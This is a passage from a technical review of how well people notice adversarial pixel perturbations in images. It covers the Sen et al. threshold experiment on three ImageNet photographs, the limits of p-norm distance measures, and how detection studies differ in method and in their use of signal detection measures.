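Part of the explanation is that the model measures how strong a texture is but not how regular it is. Wu and colleagues compare neat diagonal bars with random noise. The bars have more contrast, so the model predicts that they will hide changes better, but the noise does. They attribute this to the predictability of the bars, which lets a viewer spot whatever doesn't fit. Leaves are irregular, and foliage often already contains small bright spots where the sky shows through or a leaf reflects the sun, so one more white dot is harder to notice there than in a clear sky, where it is the only dot.

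Some attacks put their changes in textured areas for this reason. The changes may still be just as conspicuous to someone who does find them. In the textured images used by Ho and colleagues, annoyance tended to remain high even when few people detected the defect.

### Finding the pixel

A pixel can be well above the threshold and still go unnoticed because the viewer never looks at it. Sharp vision covers only a degree or two, and a 224-pixel picture on a desktop screen is about 5 degrees wide, so viewers have to move their eyes to inspect all of it. ISO notes that people can detect fainter spots when they know where to look.

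Experimenters often remove the need to search for a change. In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) showed 120 people an original photograph next to a version in which one object was brighter or darker. The pair stayed on the screen for five seconds, along with a mask that marked the object, so that visual search wouldn't affect the results. Without the mask, observers would probably have needed a larger change to notice the difference.

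Having many altered pixels partly makes up for not knowing where they are. If a viewer has a chance p of noticing each one, and the chances are independent, the probability of noticing at least one out of k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a viewer has an independent 5% chance of noticing each altered pixel, the chance of noticing at least one is 64% for 20 pixels and 92% for 50. In practice the chances aren't independent, because altered pixels can cluster and a viewer who finds one is likely to look for more. Still, viewers can notice that a picture has been altered even when each changed pixel is easy to miss.

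Comparing an altered picture with the original is hard. People often miss even large differences between two views of a scene if something interrupts their view during the change or their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call this change blindness, and it happens because viewers remember much less of a picture's detail than they think.

Comparing two pictures side by side creates such an interruption. The viewer has to inspect a spot in one picture, remember it, then move their eyes to the matching spot in the other. Each eye movement shifts the whole image on the retina, so the altered pixel produces no separate signal to draw attention to it. The viewer can find it only by happening to check that spot.

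When the two pictures alternate in the same place, the viewer doesn't have to remember either one. If an attack has changed 50 pixels, the other 50,126 stay the same and the altered ones blink. The visual system is very sensitive to sudden local changes, which draw attention even away from the centre of vision. This advantage largely disappears if a blank screen appears between the pictures for even a tenth of a second, because every part of the image then changes at once. A viewer checking for altered pixels should therefore line the pictures up exactly and switch between them without a gap.

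## The smallest changes people notice in three ImageNet photographs

Measurements of single spots on plain backgrounds only roughly indicate when people will notice altered pixels in a photograph. In 2019, Sen and colleagues measured this directly by having people step through growing changes to three ImageNet pictures. They wanted to check a common assumption in research on adversarial examples, that nobody will see a perturbation if some distance, such as L2 or L-infinity, is small enough. Of 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks with such distances. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the distance matched human perception, 50% used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

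### Ten kinds of change

The three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, had already appeared in well-known papers on adversarial examples. Sen and colleagues scaled them to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception V3, so each has 89,401 pixels and 268,203 colour values.

Eight of the ten kinds of change follow one rule. Sen and colleagues picked a set of colour values and moved all of them by the same number of levels, a. Values below 128 went up and all others went down, so a could reach 128 without any value leaving the range from 0 to 255. The sets were:

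- the red value of the centre pixel
- the red value of one random pixel
- the red values of 288 scattered pixels
- all three values of 96 scattered pixels
- the red values of 288 pixels around the animal's eyes
- all three values in a central block of 8 by 12 pixels
- all three values in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels
- every value in the picture

The other two kinds are dense perturbations from standard attacks on Inception V3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once and moves every colour value by the same small amount, in the direction that should raise the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, in this case towards a chosen wrong label: gibbon for the panda, cleaver for the macaw and guacamole for the cat. Sen and colleagues kept the pattern of each perturbation and varied its strength. Each increase in strength added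 127.5 to the L2 distance, with colour values measured from 0 to 255. That is about a quarter of a level per colour value if the change spreads evenly over the picture.

As a side effect of the rule for the other eight kinds, small changes pull most colours towards mid-grey. A change of 31 levels turns a black pixel very dark grey and a white one light grey, whereas a sparse attack might turn the black pixel white or bright red.

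### Stepping until something looks different

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All had a strong record on the site and used a desktop, laptop or tablet. Each person completed 34 trials, with one for each kind of change to each picture and four attention checks. The session took 33 minutes on average and paid $5.

Each trial began with the original picture. The right arrow key raised *a* by one level and the left arrow key lowered it by one. Participants were told to stop as soon as they noticed a change and submit that version. They knew that the changes affected pixel values and that some would be subtle, but not where to look or how far they had already gone. Anyone who saw no change at 128 levels could give up. The two dense attacks had no upper limit, though nobody went beyond 80 steps.

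Participants could go back to the original only by stepping through all the versions in between, so the altered pixels never blinked on and off. Letting participants switch directly to the original might have produced lower thresholds.

For the attention checks, Sen and colleagues used other photographs, which stayed the same for 19 steps and became very noisy at step 20. They kept only the people who submitted between steps 18 and 22 in all four checks, which left 42 of the 68. The range starts below 20 because answers clustered on both sides of 20, possibly due to keys repeating when held down.

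This filter removed people who were clicking through without looking, but it may also have removed attentive people who overshot once by three steps. The remaining 42 people were probably more careful than the average viewer. Their answers could still be off by a step or two, which matters little for a threshold of 60 levels but a lot for one of 6.

Sen and colleagues also shuffled the trials only once and gave everyone the same order. If people improved with practice or got tired, the effect fell on the same trials for all of them, so averaging over participants can't remove it.

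### How large the changes had to be

The table gives the median threshold for several kinds of change. The macaw figure follows from a published L2 distance.

| Change | Pixels changed | Picture | Median threshold, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red values, scattered | 288 | Panda | 57.5 |
| Red values, scattered | 288 | Cat | 62 |
| Red values, around the eyes | 288 | Cat | 37 |
| All three values, scattered | 96 | Panda | 31 |
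| All three values, 8 by 12 block | 96 | Cat | 35 |
| All three values, large square | 10,201 | Cat | 12 |
| All three values, large square | 10,201 | Panda | 6 |
| Whole picture | 89,401 | Panda | 9.5 |
| Whole picture | 89,401 | Macaw | 8.5 |

People generally noticed smaller changes when more pixels changed, but the panda photograph was an exception. In it, they noticed a change to the large square at 6 levels but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white fur made the edge of the square stand out. A change to the whole picture has no such edge and mostly lowers the contrast.

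Participants noticed dense attacks more easily than an even change to the whole picture. On the macaw, the median participant noticed PGD at an L2 distance of 1,049, equivalent to moving every value by about 2 levels, but noticed the even change only at 8.5 levels. This is probably because PGD moves neighbouring values in different directions, which adds grain to smooth areas.

Scattered changes on the panda became visible at 31 levels when they affected all three channels of 96 pixels, but only at 57.5 levels when they affected just the red channel of 288 pixels. Brightness may explain much of this difference. Red contributes about 30% of a pixel's grey level, so changing red by 57.5 levels shifts the grey level by only about 17. Changing all three channels by 31 levels shifts it by the full 31 if they move in the same direction, as they usually do in black or white fur.

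In the cat photograph, people noticed a change of 37 levels in 288 red values around the eyes, but when the values were scattered, they noticed only at 62 levels. Sen and colleagues had expected this because people tend to look at the eyes. However, the pixels around the eyes are also close together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of location from the effect of clustering.

### One red value in one pixel

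Many people never noticed a change to a single red value. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, a later paper on the same experiment by Sen, Zhu and colleagues, reports that participants gave up in 50.8% of judgements for the centre pixel and 51.6% for the random one. With 42 people and three pictures, that is 64 and 65 of 126 judgements. Across all ten kinds of change, participants gave up in 13.2% of judgements, or about 166 of 1,260, so these two kinds account for more than three quarters of the times people gave up.

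People who reported a change often did so well before 128 levels. The later paper gives the ratio between the largest and smallest median L2 distances at which people noticed a change, excluding those who gave up. For the panda, the ratio is 142.6 and the largest distance, for changes to the whole picture, is about 4,920. The smallest must therefore be 34.5, and only a change to a single colour value can produce a distance that small. The same calculation gives 46 levels for the macaw.

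In about half the judgements, people saw no change at 128 levels, while in many of the others they saw one at a third of that. This suggests that the size of the change wasn't the main obstacle for some of the people who gave up. They may never have looked at the right pixel, or it may have been too small to see on their screen.

Some reports may also have been mistaken. No trial left the picture unchanged up to 128, so nobody knows how often people would have reported a change that wasn't there. The attention checks caught false reports only before step 18. Participants expected a change in every trial and had read in the instructions that payment would depend on their performance, which may have made them reluctant to give up.

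Changing only the red channel of one pixel is a weak version of a one-pixel attack. Moving red by 128 levels shifts the pixel's grey level by about 38, whereas moving all three channels by 128 in the same direction shifts it by 128. The experiment didn't test changing all three channels of a single pixel.

### Testing for a fixed threshold

Sen and colleagues restated the usual assumption about distances as their "central hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, each photograph has its own threshold, and a typical observer notices a perturbation exactly when its p-norm (the general formula behind L1 and L2) reaches that threshold. The exponent p is the same for every photograph.

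If this is true, all the barely noticeable versions of a photograph must be at the same distance from it. Testing that requires choosing a value of p. To test every p at once, Sen and colleagues used the changes in which s colour values all move by a levels. For these, the distance simplifies to

a · s^(1/p).

Two changes with the same s should therefore become visible at the same a, whatever p is. If one change affects more values than another, it should become visible at a smaller a.

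The experiment contradicted all of these predictions. The table lists the nine tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of change had the same distribution of answers. (It is unrelated to the exponent p.) To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1%, a difference counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.0011.

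| Changes compared | Picture | Quantity that should match | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and 96 scattered pixels | Panda | L1 distance | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| PGD and whole picture | Macaw | L2 distance | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 8 by 12 block and large square | Cat | L-infinity distance | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Red values, scattered and around the eyes | Cat | Levels | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 288 scattered red values and 96 scattered pixels | Panda | Levels | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
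| Large square and whole picture | Panda | Levels (square should need more) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 by 12 block and whole picture | Cat | Earth mover's distance | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Whole picture and FGSM | Panda | 1 − SSIM | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 288 scattered red values and PGD | Macaw | Network features | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The two tests with 288 colour values on each side are the most important because the hypothesis fails them for every choice of p. The L0 distance stays the same as a grows, so it can't explain why people see a change at 60 levels that they missed at 20.

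Sen and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares entire distributions of answers, for every comparison except the one between the large square and the whole picture. This test can include people who gave up, since their thresholds must be above 128. But it treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different people, although the same 42 people gave both, so the p-values are only approximate. Sen and colleagues compared the large square with the whole picture using a t-test, which they ran after noticing the odd reversal in their data, so that p-value is somewhat less convincing than it looks.

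### Why the 3-norm came closest

Some distances matched human perception much less closely than others. The next table shows the values of a · s^(1/p) calculated from the medians for the panda. If a distance matched human perception, all four numbers in its column would be equal.

| Change to the panda | a | s | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red values, scattered | 57.5 | 288 | 976 | 380 |
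| 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 288 | 526 | 205 |
| Large square | 6 | 30,603 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 9.5 | 268,203 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Largest divided by smallest | | | 9.4 | 3.3 |

For L1, the largest number would be 285 times the smallest. For L-infinity, which equals a, it would be 9.6 times the smallest. A low exponent gives too much weight to how many values change, and a very high one gives too little. The whole picture has 931 times as many colour values as the 96 scattered pixels, so with the same a, its L2 distance is 31 times as large, its 3-norm about 10 times as large and its L-infinity distance the same. But people needed about a third as large a change when it covered the whole picture.

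The best exponent p depends on which changes are compared. Giving the 96 scattered pixels and the large square the same distance requires a p of 2.8. Matching the scattered pixels with the whole picture requires 5.8, and matching the scattered red values with the large square requires 2.1. An exponent of 3 is a compromise. No positive p can make the two scattered changes match, because they have the same s, or make the large square match the whole picture.

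Exponents near 3 also appear in vision research. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (To, Lovell and colleagues, 2008) asked people to rate how different two images of natural scenes looked. Some pairs differed in one way, such as colour or the position of an object, and others in two ways at once. If R₁ and R₂ are the ratings for the separate differences, the formula (R₁ᵐ + R₂ᵐ)^(1/m) best predicted the combined rating when m was 2.84. With that exponent, two differences rated 20 each would be rated about 26 together instead of 40.

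To and colleagues say that experiments on detecting simple striped patterns give a similar exponent, about 3.5. This makes the 3-norm result less surprising, but the findings differ. To and colleagues' formula combines ratings of visible differences, whereas Sen and colleagues combined raw colour values, which the eye doesn't weigh equally.

### Other measures, and how to rank them

Sen and colleagues tested three alternatives to pixel distances. The earth mover's distance treats each picture as a histogram of its values and measures how far the values must move to turn one histogram into the other. SSIM, a similarity score that people often use to judge compressed images, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The third measures how far a change shifts the 2,048 numbers in the final hidden layer of Inception V3.

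Feature distances in the network were very different for dense attacks than for other changes. At the point where people noticed a difference in the macaw, the median feature distance was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD. This isn't surprising, because PGD's perturbation was built to disrupt Inception V3. A classifier's features are a poor measure of visibility when the change was designed to fool that classifier.

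Sen and colleagues divided each barely noticeable distance by the size of the original picture under the same measure, then ranked the measures by the standard deviation of the results. The 3-norm had the lowest standard deviation. Sen's dissertation, *Learning with the Help of a Teacher* (2020), gives the rest of the order: L2, earth mover's distance, L1, 1 − SSIM, L-infinity and network features.

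The later paper ranks the measures differently. For each measure, it takes the median threshold for each kind of change and divides the largest median by the smallest. A perfect measure would score 1.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| Network features (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
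| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |

(The paper prints 499,559 for L1 on the macaw, but its other figures imply 49,559.)

By this ratio, L-infinity rises from second-to-last place to first on the panda and second on the other two pictures. The ratio depends only on the two most extreme kinds of change, and one of them is often the change to a single red value. Compared with a change to the whole picture, that change has a tiny L1 distance but not a tiny L-infinity distance. The standard deviation depends on all the answers, so a few tiny distances affect it much less.

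These medians exclude participants who gave up, which makes a single red value look easier to see than it was. Sen and colleagues repeated the calculation using the threshold at which a quarter of all participants had noticed the change, counting those who gave up as never noticing. The 3-norm again did best on the macaw and the cat, with ratios of 5.7 and 7.6, and L-infinity did best on the panda, with 17.1. The 3-norm is therefore a reasonable choice among these measures, but even at best it is wrong by a factor of more than 5.

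### From these thresholds to sparse attacks

The 96 scattered pixels are the closest match to a current sparse attack. They make up 0.11% of the picture, while the 50-pixel budget in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* makes up 0.10% of a smaller picture. Half of the participants noticed the scattered pixels on the panda when they changed by 31 levels or less. An attack that moves a colour value to the farther end of its range changes it by at least 128 levels, over four times as much. Moving a value to the nearer end can change it less, but the one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues changed colour values by 158 levels on average.

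A change to fewer pixels would have to be larger to be visible. If the 3-norm at the threshold stays the same, the threshold rises from 31 levels for 96 pixels to 39 for 50 pixels and 52 for 20. If the L2 norm stays the same instead, it rises to 43 and 68. Only the L1 norm, which fits the data far worse, puts the threshold for 20 pixels above 128 levels. These figures are extrapolated from a single picture, but they suggest that most people in the same experiment would notice a typical full-range attack on 50 pixels, and probably one on 20.

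The panda may be an unusually easy case. In black or white fur, a pixel's three channels mostly move in the same direction, so the whole change affects brightness. In a coloured area, the channels can move in opposite directions, so their effects on brightness partly cancel out. For example, if a pixel has red at 150, green at 110 and blue at 90, a change of 31 levels lowers the red and raises the other two, so its grey level rises by only about 12.

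The experiment also used random pixels, whereas the altered pixels in the *SparseFool* animal pictures tended to cluster around the head. If the lower threshold around the cat's eyes is typical, changes there would be easier to notice than random ones. An attack might instead choose pixels in busy areas that hide them better, but the experiment did not test this.

These thresholds come from people who expected a change and could return to the original, so they may be too low for someone who sees only the altered photograph. Participants used their own screens, and Sen and colleagues didn't control the viewing distance or how large each pixel appeared. Three photographs are too few to show how much the thresholds vary across ImageNet.

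In the cat photograph, a sparse perturbation fooled a classifier before most people noticed it. Inception V3 changed its classification to "lynx" when all the values in the 8 by 12 block on the cat moved by 20 levels or more, while the median participant noticed nothing until 35 levels. This is only one picture, the classifier confused two similar animals, and some participants must have noticed the block before 35 levels. The usual magnitude cap of 8 levels would have ruled out this change but allowed the FGSM perturbation of the panda, which people typically noticed at 4 levels.

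## How the question put to observers changes the answer

Sen and colleagues let people step back and forth between a photograph and its altered versions until they noticed a difference. Other researchers have asked people to name what an altered picture shows, compare two briefly flashed pictures, sort pictures into altered and untouched, or rate how real each one looks. The results range from chance level to almost perfect detection. Most of these experiments used dense perturbations, so their percentages don't carry over to sparse attacks, but the procedures would raise the same problems with both kinds.

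### Naming the object

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used sparse, full-range changes in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, but on handwritten digits rather than photographs. The digits came from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images with 784 pixels each. The attack set selected pixels to maximum brightness until LeNet, an early neural network, classified the digit as a different one chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 pixels, about 4% of the image.

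People on Mechanical Turk said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, 90% when up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 pixels) were changed, and 71% when more were changed. Papernot and colleagues concluded that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation introduced to craft adversarial samples".

Nobody asked participants whether the digits looked altered, so their answers don't show that the changes were imperceptible. Someone who saw white specks around a 4 and answered "4" would be counted as unable to see the specks. Papernot and colleagues could evidently see the changes, since they call them "speckles" and remark that darkened pixels seem harder to detect than brightened ones. The changes also seem to have affected participants slightly. In a further test that varied how much each pixel's brightness changed, people named about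 95% of the digits correctly overall, but only about 90% when the brightness changed by the full range.

In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, 14.29% would be about 7,170 pixels, over 70 times the largest budget in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Almost everyone would notice that many stray pixels in corner colours, but many people could probably still name the animal in the photograph.

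The sample size is also unclear. The paper reports 349 participants in total, but its three groups add up to 461, so some people may have taken part more than once.

The task resembles the work of a clerk who types in numbers from scanned forms. The clerk would catch the classifier's error by reading a different digit, whether or not the specks looked suspicious. For that purpose, it is right to measure whether observers name the digit correctly.

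### Guessing the classifier's mistake

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people a different question about 100 of the same altered digits. They explained that a machine had misread each one and asked which wrong digit it had given. Participants chose from ten clean digits, ruling out the correct one. Of the 164 people in the analysis, 89% matched the machine's answer more often than chance. As a group, participants also matched it more often than chance on 73 of the 100 images.

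If the altered pixels had been invisible, participants would have seen only the original digit. The original digit would probably have helped them little, because Papernot and colleagues aimed their attack at each of the nine wrong digits in turn. Participants must therefore have been using the changed pixels.

However, with nine possible answers, participants could beat chance and still be wrong most of the time. They also knew that every digit had fooled a machine, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed the changes unprompted.

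Zhou and Firestone recognised that these digits were an easy case, since the changes sometimes covered 14% of the image and interfered with the digit. They therefore ran another experiment with 22 photographs in which an attack had changed about 2% of the pixels, all in one corner. Participants saw the machine's wrong label next to a random one, with example photographs of each. 87% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance, and every photograph was matched to that label more often than chance. The altered corner sometimes looked like a miniature version of the object in the machine's label.

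Scattered pixels are less likely than a single block to form a picture of anything. At the attacked network's input size of 299 by 299, a block covering 2% of the image contains almost 1,800 pixels, while a typical sparse attack changes far fewer. People might easily spot the scattered pixels and still have no idea which label the classifier gave.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the wrong label from faint dense changes either, because such changes may be too weak to see. They think this failure would reflect the limits of eyesight more than how people recognise objects.

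These participants are in much the same position as an engineer looking for the causes of a classifier's known errors. A person screening new pictures has no list of known errors to start from.

### Same or different

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) looked for tiny dense perturbations that change the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system, and tested whether people could see these perturbations. In each trial, participants saw one picture, a plain grey screen and then a second picture, each for a tenth of a second. They had to say whether the two pictures were completely identical.

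The two pictures were identical in half of the trials, so guessing would give 50% correct. For perturbations with an L2 distance of 1, participants scored 51%. Inattention doesn't explain this, because they scored 97.4% on the one trial in ten that showed two entirely different photographs. But that check is very easy, so it can't show whether the procedure would reveal a small change that people can see.

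An L2 distance of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, changes each colour value by only about two thirds of a level out of 255. Guo and colleagues point out that turning a single pixel from black to white produces a larger distance, 1.73. Full-range attacks on 50 pixels can produce distances many times larger than that, so the near-chance result has almost no bearing on them.

The procedure could also make those attacks hard to see, for a different reason. A tenth of a second is too short to move the eyes to another part of the picture, and the grey screen hides any flicker. A participant could therefore miss a magenta pixel near the edge that anyone would find within a few seconds. The closest everyday case is scrolling quickly past two copies of the same picture.

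### Altered or untouched, without the original

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, asked participants to judge photographs of faces without the originals for comparison. The attacks limited the L2 distance between the original and altered photographs, but not the number of pixels changed. Participants first saw one unaltered face and one with a very strong perturbation. Each participant then judged ten pictures as altered, not altered or impossible to tell.

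Eleven people judged each picture, and Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues scored only the majority answer. The results varied greatly between attacks with the same limit on perturbation size. At a limit of 18, the majority judged 99% of the pictures correctly for an attack called Square but only 56% for one called Bandits. Square always uses the full limit, while Bandits stops once it has fooled the face-recognition system, so its average perturbation was less than half as large.

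A majority vote makes people look more perceptive than they are individually. If each of 11 people has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right almost 99% of the time. The score also combines altered and untouched pictures, so when half the pictures are altered, a panel that calls everything untouched scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The survey used photographs of birds, with dense attacks capped at 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. Participants saw examples of untouched, barely altered and strongly altered pictures, then judged whether each of 50 pictures was perturbed. They almost always missed changes of 1/255, but caught most at 4/255 and over 80% at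 8/255.

These participants had more help than a real inspector would have. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one untouched and four altered, so they could compare a picture with another version they remembered. Anyone who noticed that four fifths of the pictures were altered could also have become more likely to answer "perturbed".

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports much lower detection rates for dense perturbations. Its participants saw 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures. They labelled 42% of the altered ones "perturbed" when the perturbations were capped at 16/255, and 27.4% when they were capped at 8/255. The paper concludes that 58% of the pictures at the higher cap would pass a human check, even though the participants were looking for perturbations.

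At a cap of 8/255, people detected over 80% of altered pictures in one study and 27.4% in the other. Differences in the attacks and photographs could explain part of the gap. People in the two studies may also have differed in how willing they were to call a picture altered, and these percentages can't separate that from how well they could see the changes.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

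The missing figure is the false-alarm rate, the share of untouched pictures that people call altered. A person who answers "altered" every time has a hit rate of 100% without detecting anything, because their false-alarm rate is also 100%.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every picture arouses some amount of suspicion and that the observer answers "altered" when the suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. Altered pictures arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

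d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.05.

Sensitivity, written d′ (d-prime), is how well an observer can tell the two groups apart. At a d′ of 0, the observer is guessing. If the two kinds of error are equally common, a d′ of 1 gives 69% correct answers and a d′ of 2 gives 84%. Moving the criterion changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ the same.

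In the following example, two groups of observers each judge 100 altered and 100 untouched pictures. Both groups catch 42 of the altered ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures called altered | 42 | 42 |
| Untouched pictures called altered | 2 | 40 |
| z(H) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| z(F) | −2.05 | −0.25 |
| d′ | 1.85 | 0.05 |
| Correct answers if both errors were equally common | 82% | 51% |

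Both groups miss 58% of the altered pictures. Group B is practically guessing, since it answers "altered" almost as often for untouched pictures as for altered ones. Group A can tell altered pictures from untouched ones quite well but answers "altered" only when it is nearly certain.

Group A's figures come from *Pushing the Frontier* at a cap of 16/255, where participants correctly labelled 98% of the untouched pictures "clean". With the same sensitivity but a more balanced criterion, they would have missed only about 18% of the altered pictures. At a cap of 8/255, the false-alarm rate was 6.9% and d′ comes to 0.88. With a balanced criterion, participants would have missed about 33% of the altered pictures at that cap, compared with the 72.6% they did miss.

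These estimates are rough because each participant judged only 25 untouched pictures, so a 2% error rate amounts to one mistake for every two participants. The value of d′ would be 2.12 if the true rate were 1% and 1.55 if it were 4%. Either way, the participants could see much more than "58% passed" suggests.

The index also helps compare the two results at 8/255. Observers with a d′ of 0.88 who caught 80% of altered pictures would also call about 48% of untouched ones altered. Unless the bird survey had a false-alarm rate near that, its participants were better at telling the pictures apart. Redgrave and Czajka give their false-alarm rate only as a point on a graph, so the figures in their text don't allow an exact comparison.

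How strict observers should be depends on the task. Suppose a website receives a million photographs, 1,000 of them altered, and its moderators have the same hit and false-alarm rates as Group A. They would flag 420 of the altered photographs and about 20,000 untouched ones. Only 2% of the flagged photographs would be altered, so the moderators would have good reason to be even stricter. Observers in the experiments had much less reason to be strict, because often at least half of the pictures were altered.

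Full-range sparse changes might not fit the bell-curve model well. A viewer who finds a bright magenta pixel in a grey wall will probably be certain the image was changed, while one who never looks there will suspect nothing. Such viewers could have a modest hit rate and almost no false alarms, and more time to search would raise the hit rate. A study of sparse attacks would therefore need to report both rates and how long people looked.

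### Choosing the most suspicious pictures

In a second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier*, the instructions fixed how many pictures each participant would pick as perturbed. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all perturbed with a cap of 16/255. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

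Participants picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2, the paper's own method. These percentages must average 50% because each participant had to pick 20 of 40 pictures. The average would have been the same if all four attacks had been obvious or if nobody could see any of them.

The experiment can therefore rank the attacks but can't show that any of them is hard to see. M-Attack-V2's 32% depends on which other attacks were included, and it would probably have been higher without AnyAttack, which observers chose so often.

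### Rating how real a picture looks

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how sure people are. *SCOOTER* instead uses a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with "unsure" in the middle. In its main experiments, 346 people each rated 50 untouched ImageNet photographs and 50 altered pictures, for a total of 34,600 ratings. They saw the pictures one at a time, without the originals, and spent about six to eight seconds on each.

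The altered pictures came from six unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on pixel distance from the original. Three change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to redraw some or all of the photograph. None of the six is sparse, but the instructions did cover sparse changes. Participants were told to rate pictures with defective ("dead") pixels as modified, so they couldn't dismiss a stray pixel as a camera fault.

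The researchers invited 599 people and excluded a large share of them, mostly for failing a colour-vision test or a check that they understood the task. Many who failed the colour-vision test may not have been paying attention. The people who remained were probably more careful than ordinary viewers.

The table gives the average ratings for each attack. A different group of people rated each one.

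| Attack | Method | Untouched pictures | Altered pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts all colours | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

People were far from certain about untouched photographs, and their average rating was never much above 1 ("probably real"). They had been told in the instructions that the photographs dated from the early 2000s, might be of low quality and might have odd colours from indoor lighting, but ordinary flaws still seem to have made them somewhat suspicious. Since real photographs don't get perfect scores either, this matters for any claim that people took an altered picture for a real one.

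The ratings of untouched photographs also depended on which altered ones appeared among them. All six groups saw random selections from the same 2,966 untouched photographs, but the average rating of these was 1.03 when they were mixed with Natural Color Fool images and only 0.59 when they were mixed with AdvPP images. Natural Color Fool often produces garish colours that make an untouched photograph look unaltered by comparison. AdvPP's changes are subtler, and participants who saw them seem to have become more suspicious of every photograph. They also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 in the first four experiments.

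An attack can therefore raise the false-alarm rate as well as lower the hit rate. This alone could mislead researchers who compare altered pictures from one experiment with untouched pictures from another. The same applies to sparse attacks, because participants who have just seen several pictures with stray pixels may start to suspect that glints of light in an untouched picture are alterations.

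A picture editor deciding how far to trust a photograph is in a similar position to these raters. The editor would probably have more information, such as where the photograph came from, and could also act on mild suspicion by asking for the original file.

### Testing whether pictures look equally real

To show that an attack is imperceptible, researchers need evidence that people respond to altered and untouched pictures in the same way. An ordinary significance test can't provide that evidence because it starts by assuming there is no difference. Small, noisy studies rarely produce a low p-value, so anyone could make an attack look invisible by testing only a few people.

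*SCOOTER* reverses the burden of proof with an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average ratings of altered and untouched pictures differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack counts as imperceptible only if two tests, each with a p-value below 0.05, rule out a gap that large in either direction. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

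Three invented studies show how the two approaches can disagree. The standard error is a measure of how uncertain each estimated gap is.

| Estimated gap | Standard error | p-value for a difference | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.63 | No difference found | Fails |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Difference found | Passes |
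| 1.1 | 0.1 | Below 0.001 | 0.94 to 1.26 | Difference found | Fails |

In the first row, the study is too small to be conclusive, but a careless author could report that people saw no significant difference. In the second row, people rate altered pictures slightly lower, but the difference is negligible under the chosen tolerance.

All six attacks in *SCOOTER* failed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't by itself prove that a difference exists, as the first row shows, but these rating gaps were between 5 and 14 times the tolerance, and the p-value for ruling out higher ratings of untouched pictures was 1.000 for every attack. AdvPP had the smallest gap and fooled the classifier on only 8% of the photographs, while Natural Color Fool had the largest gap and fooled it on 92%.

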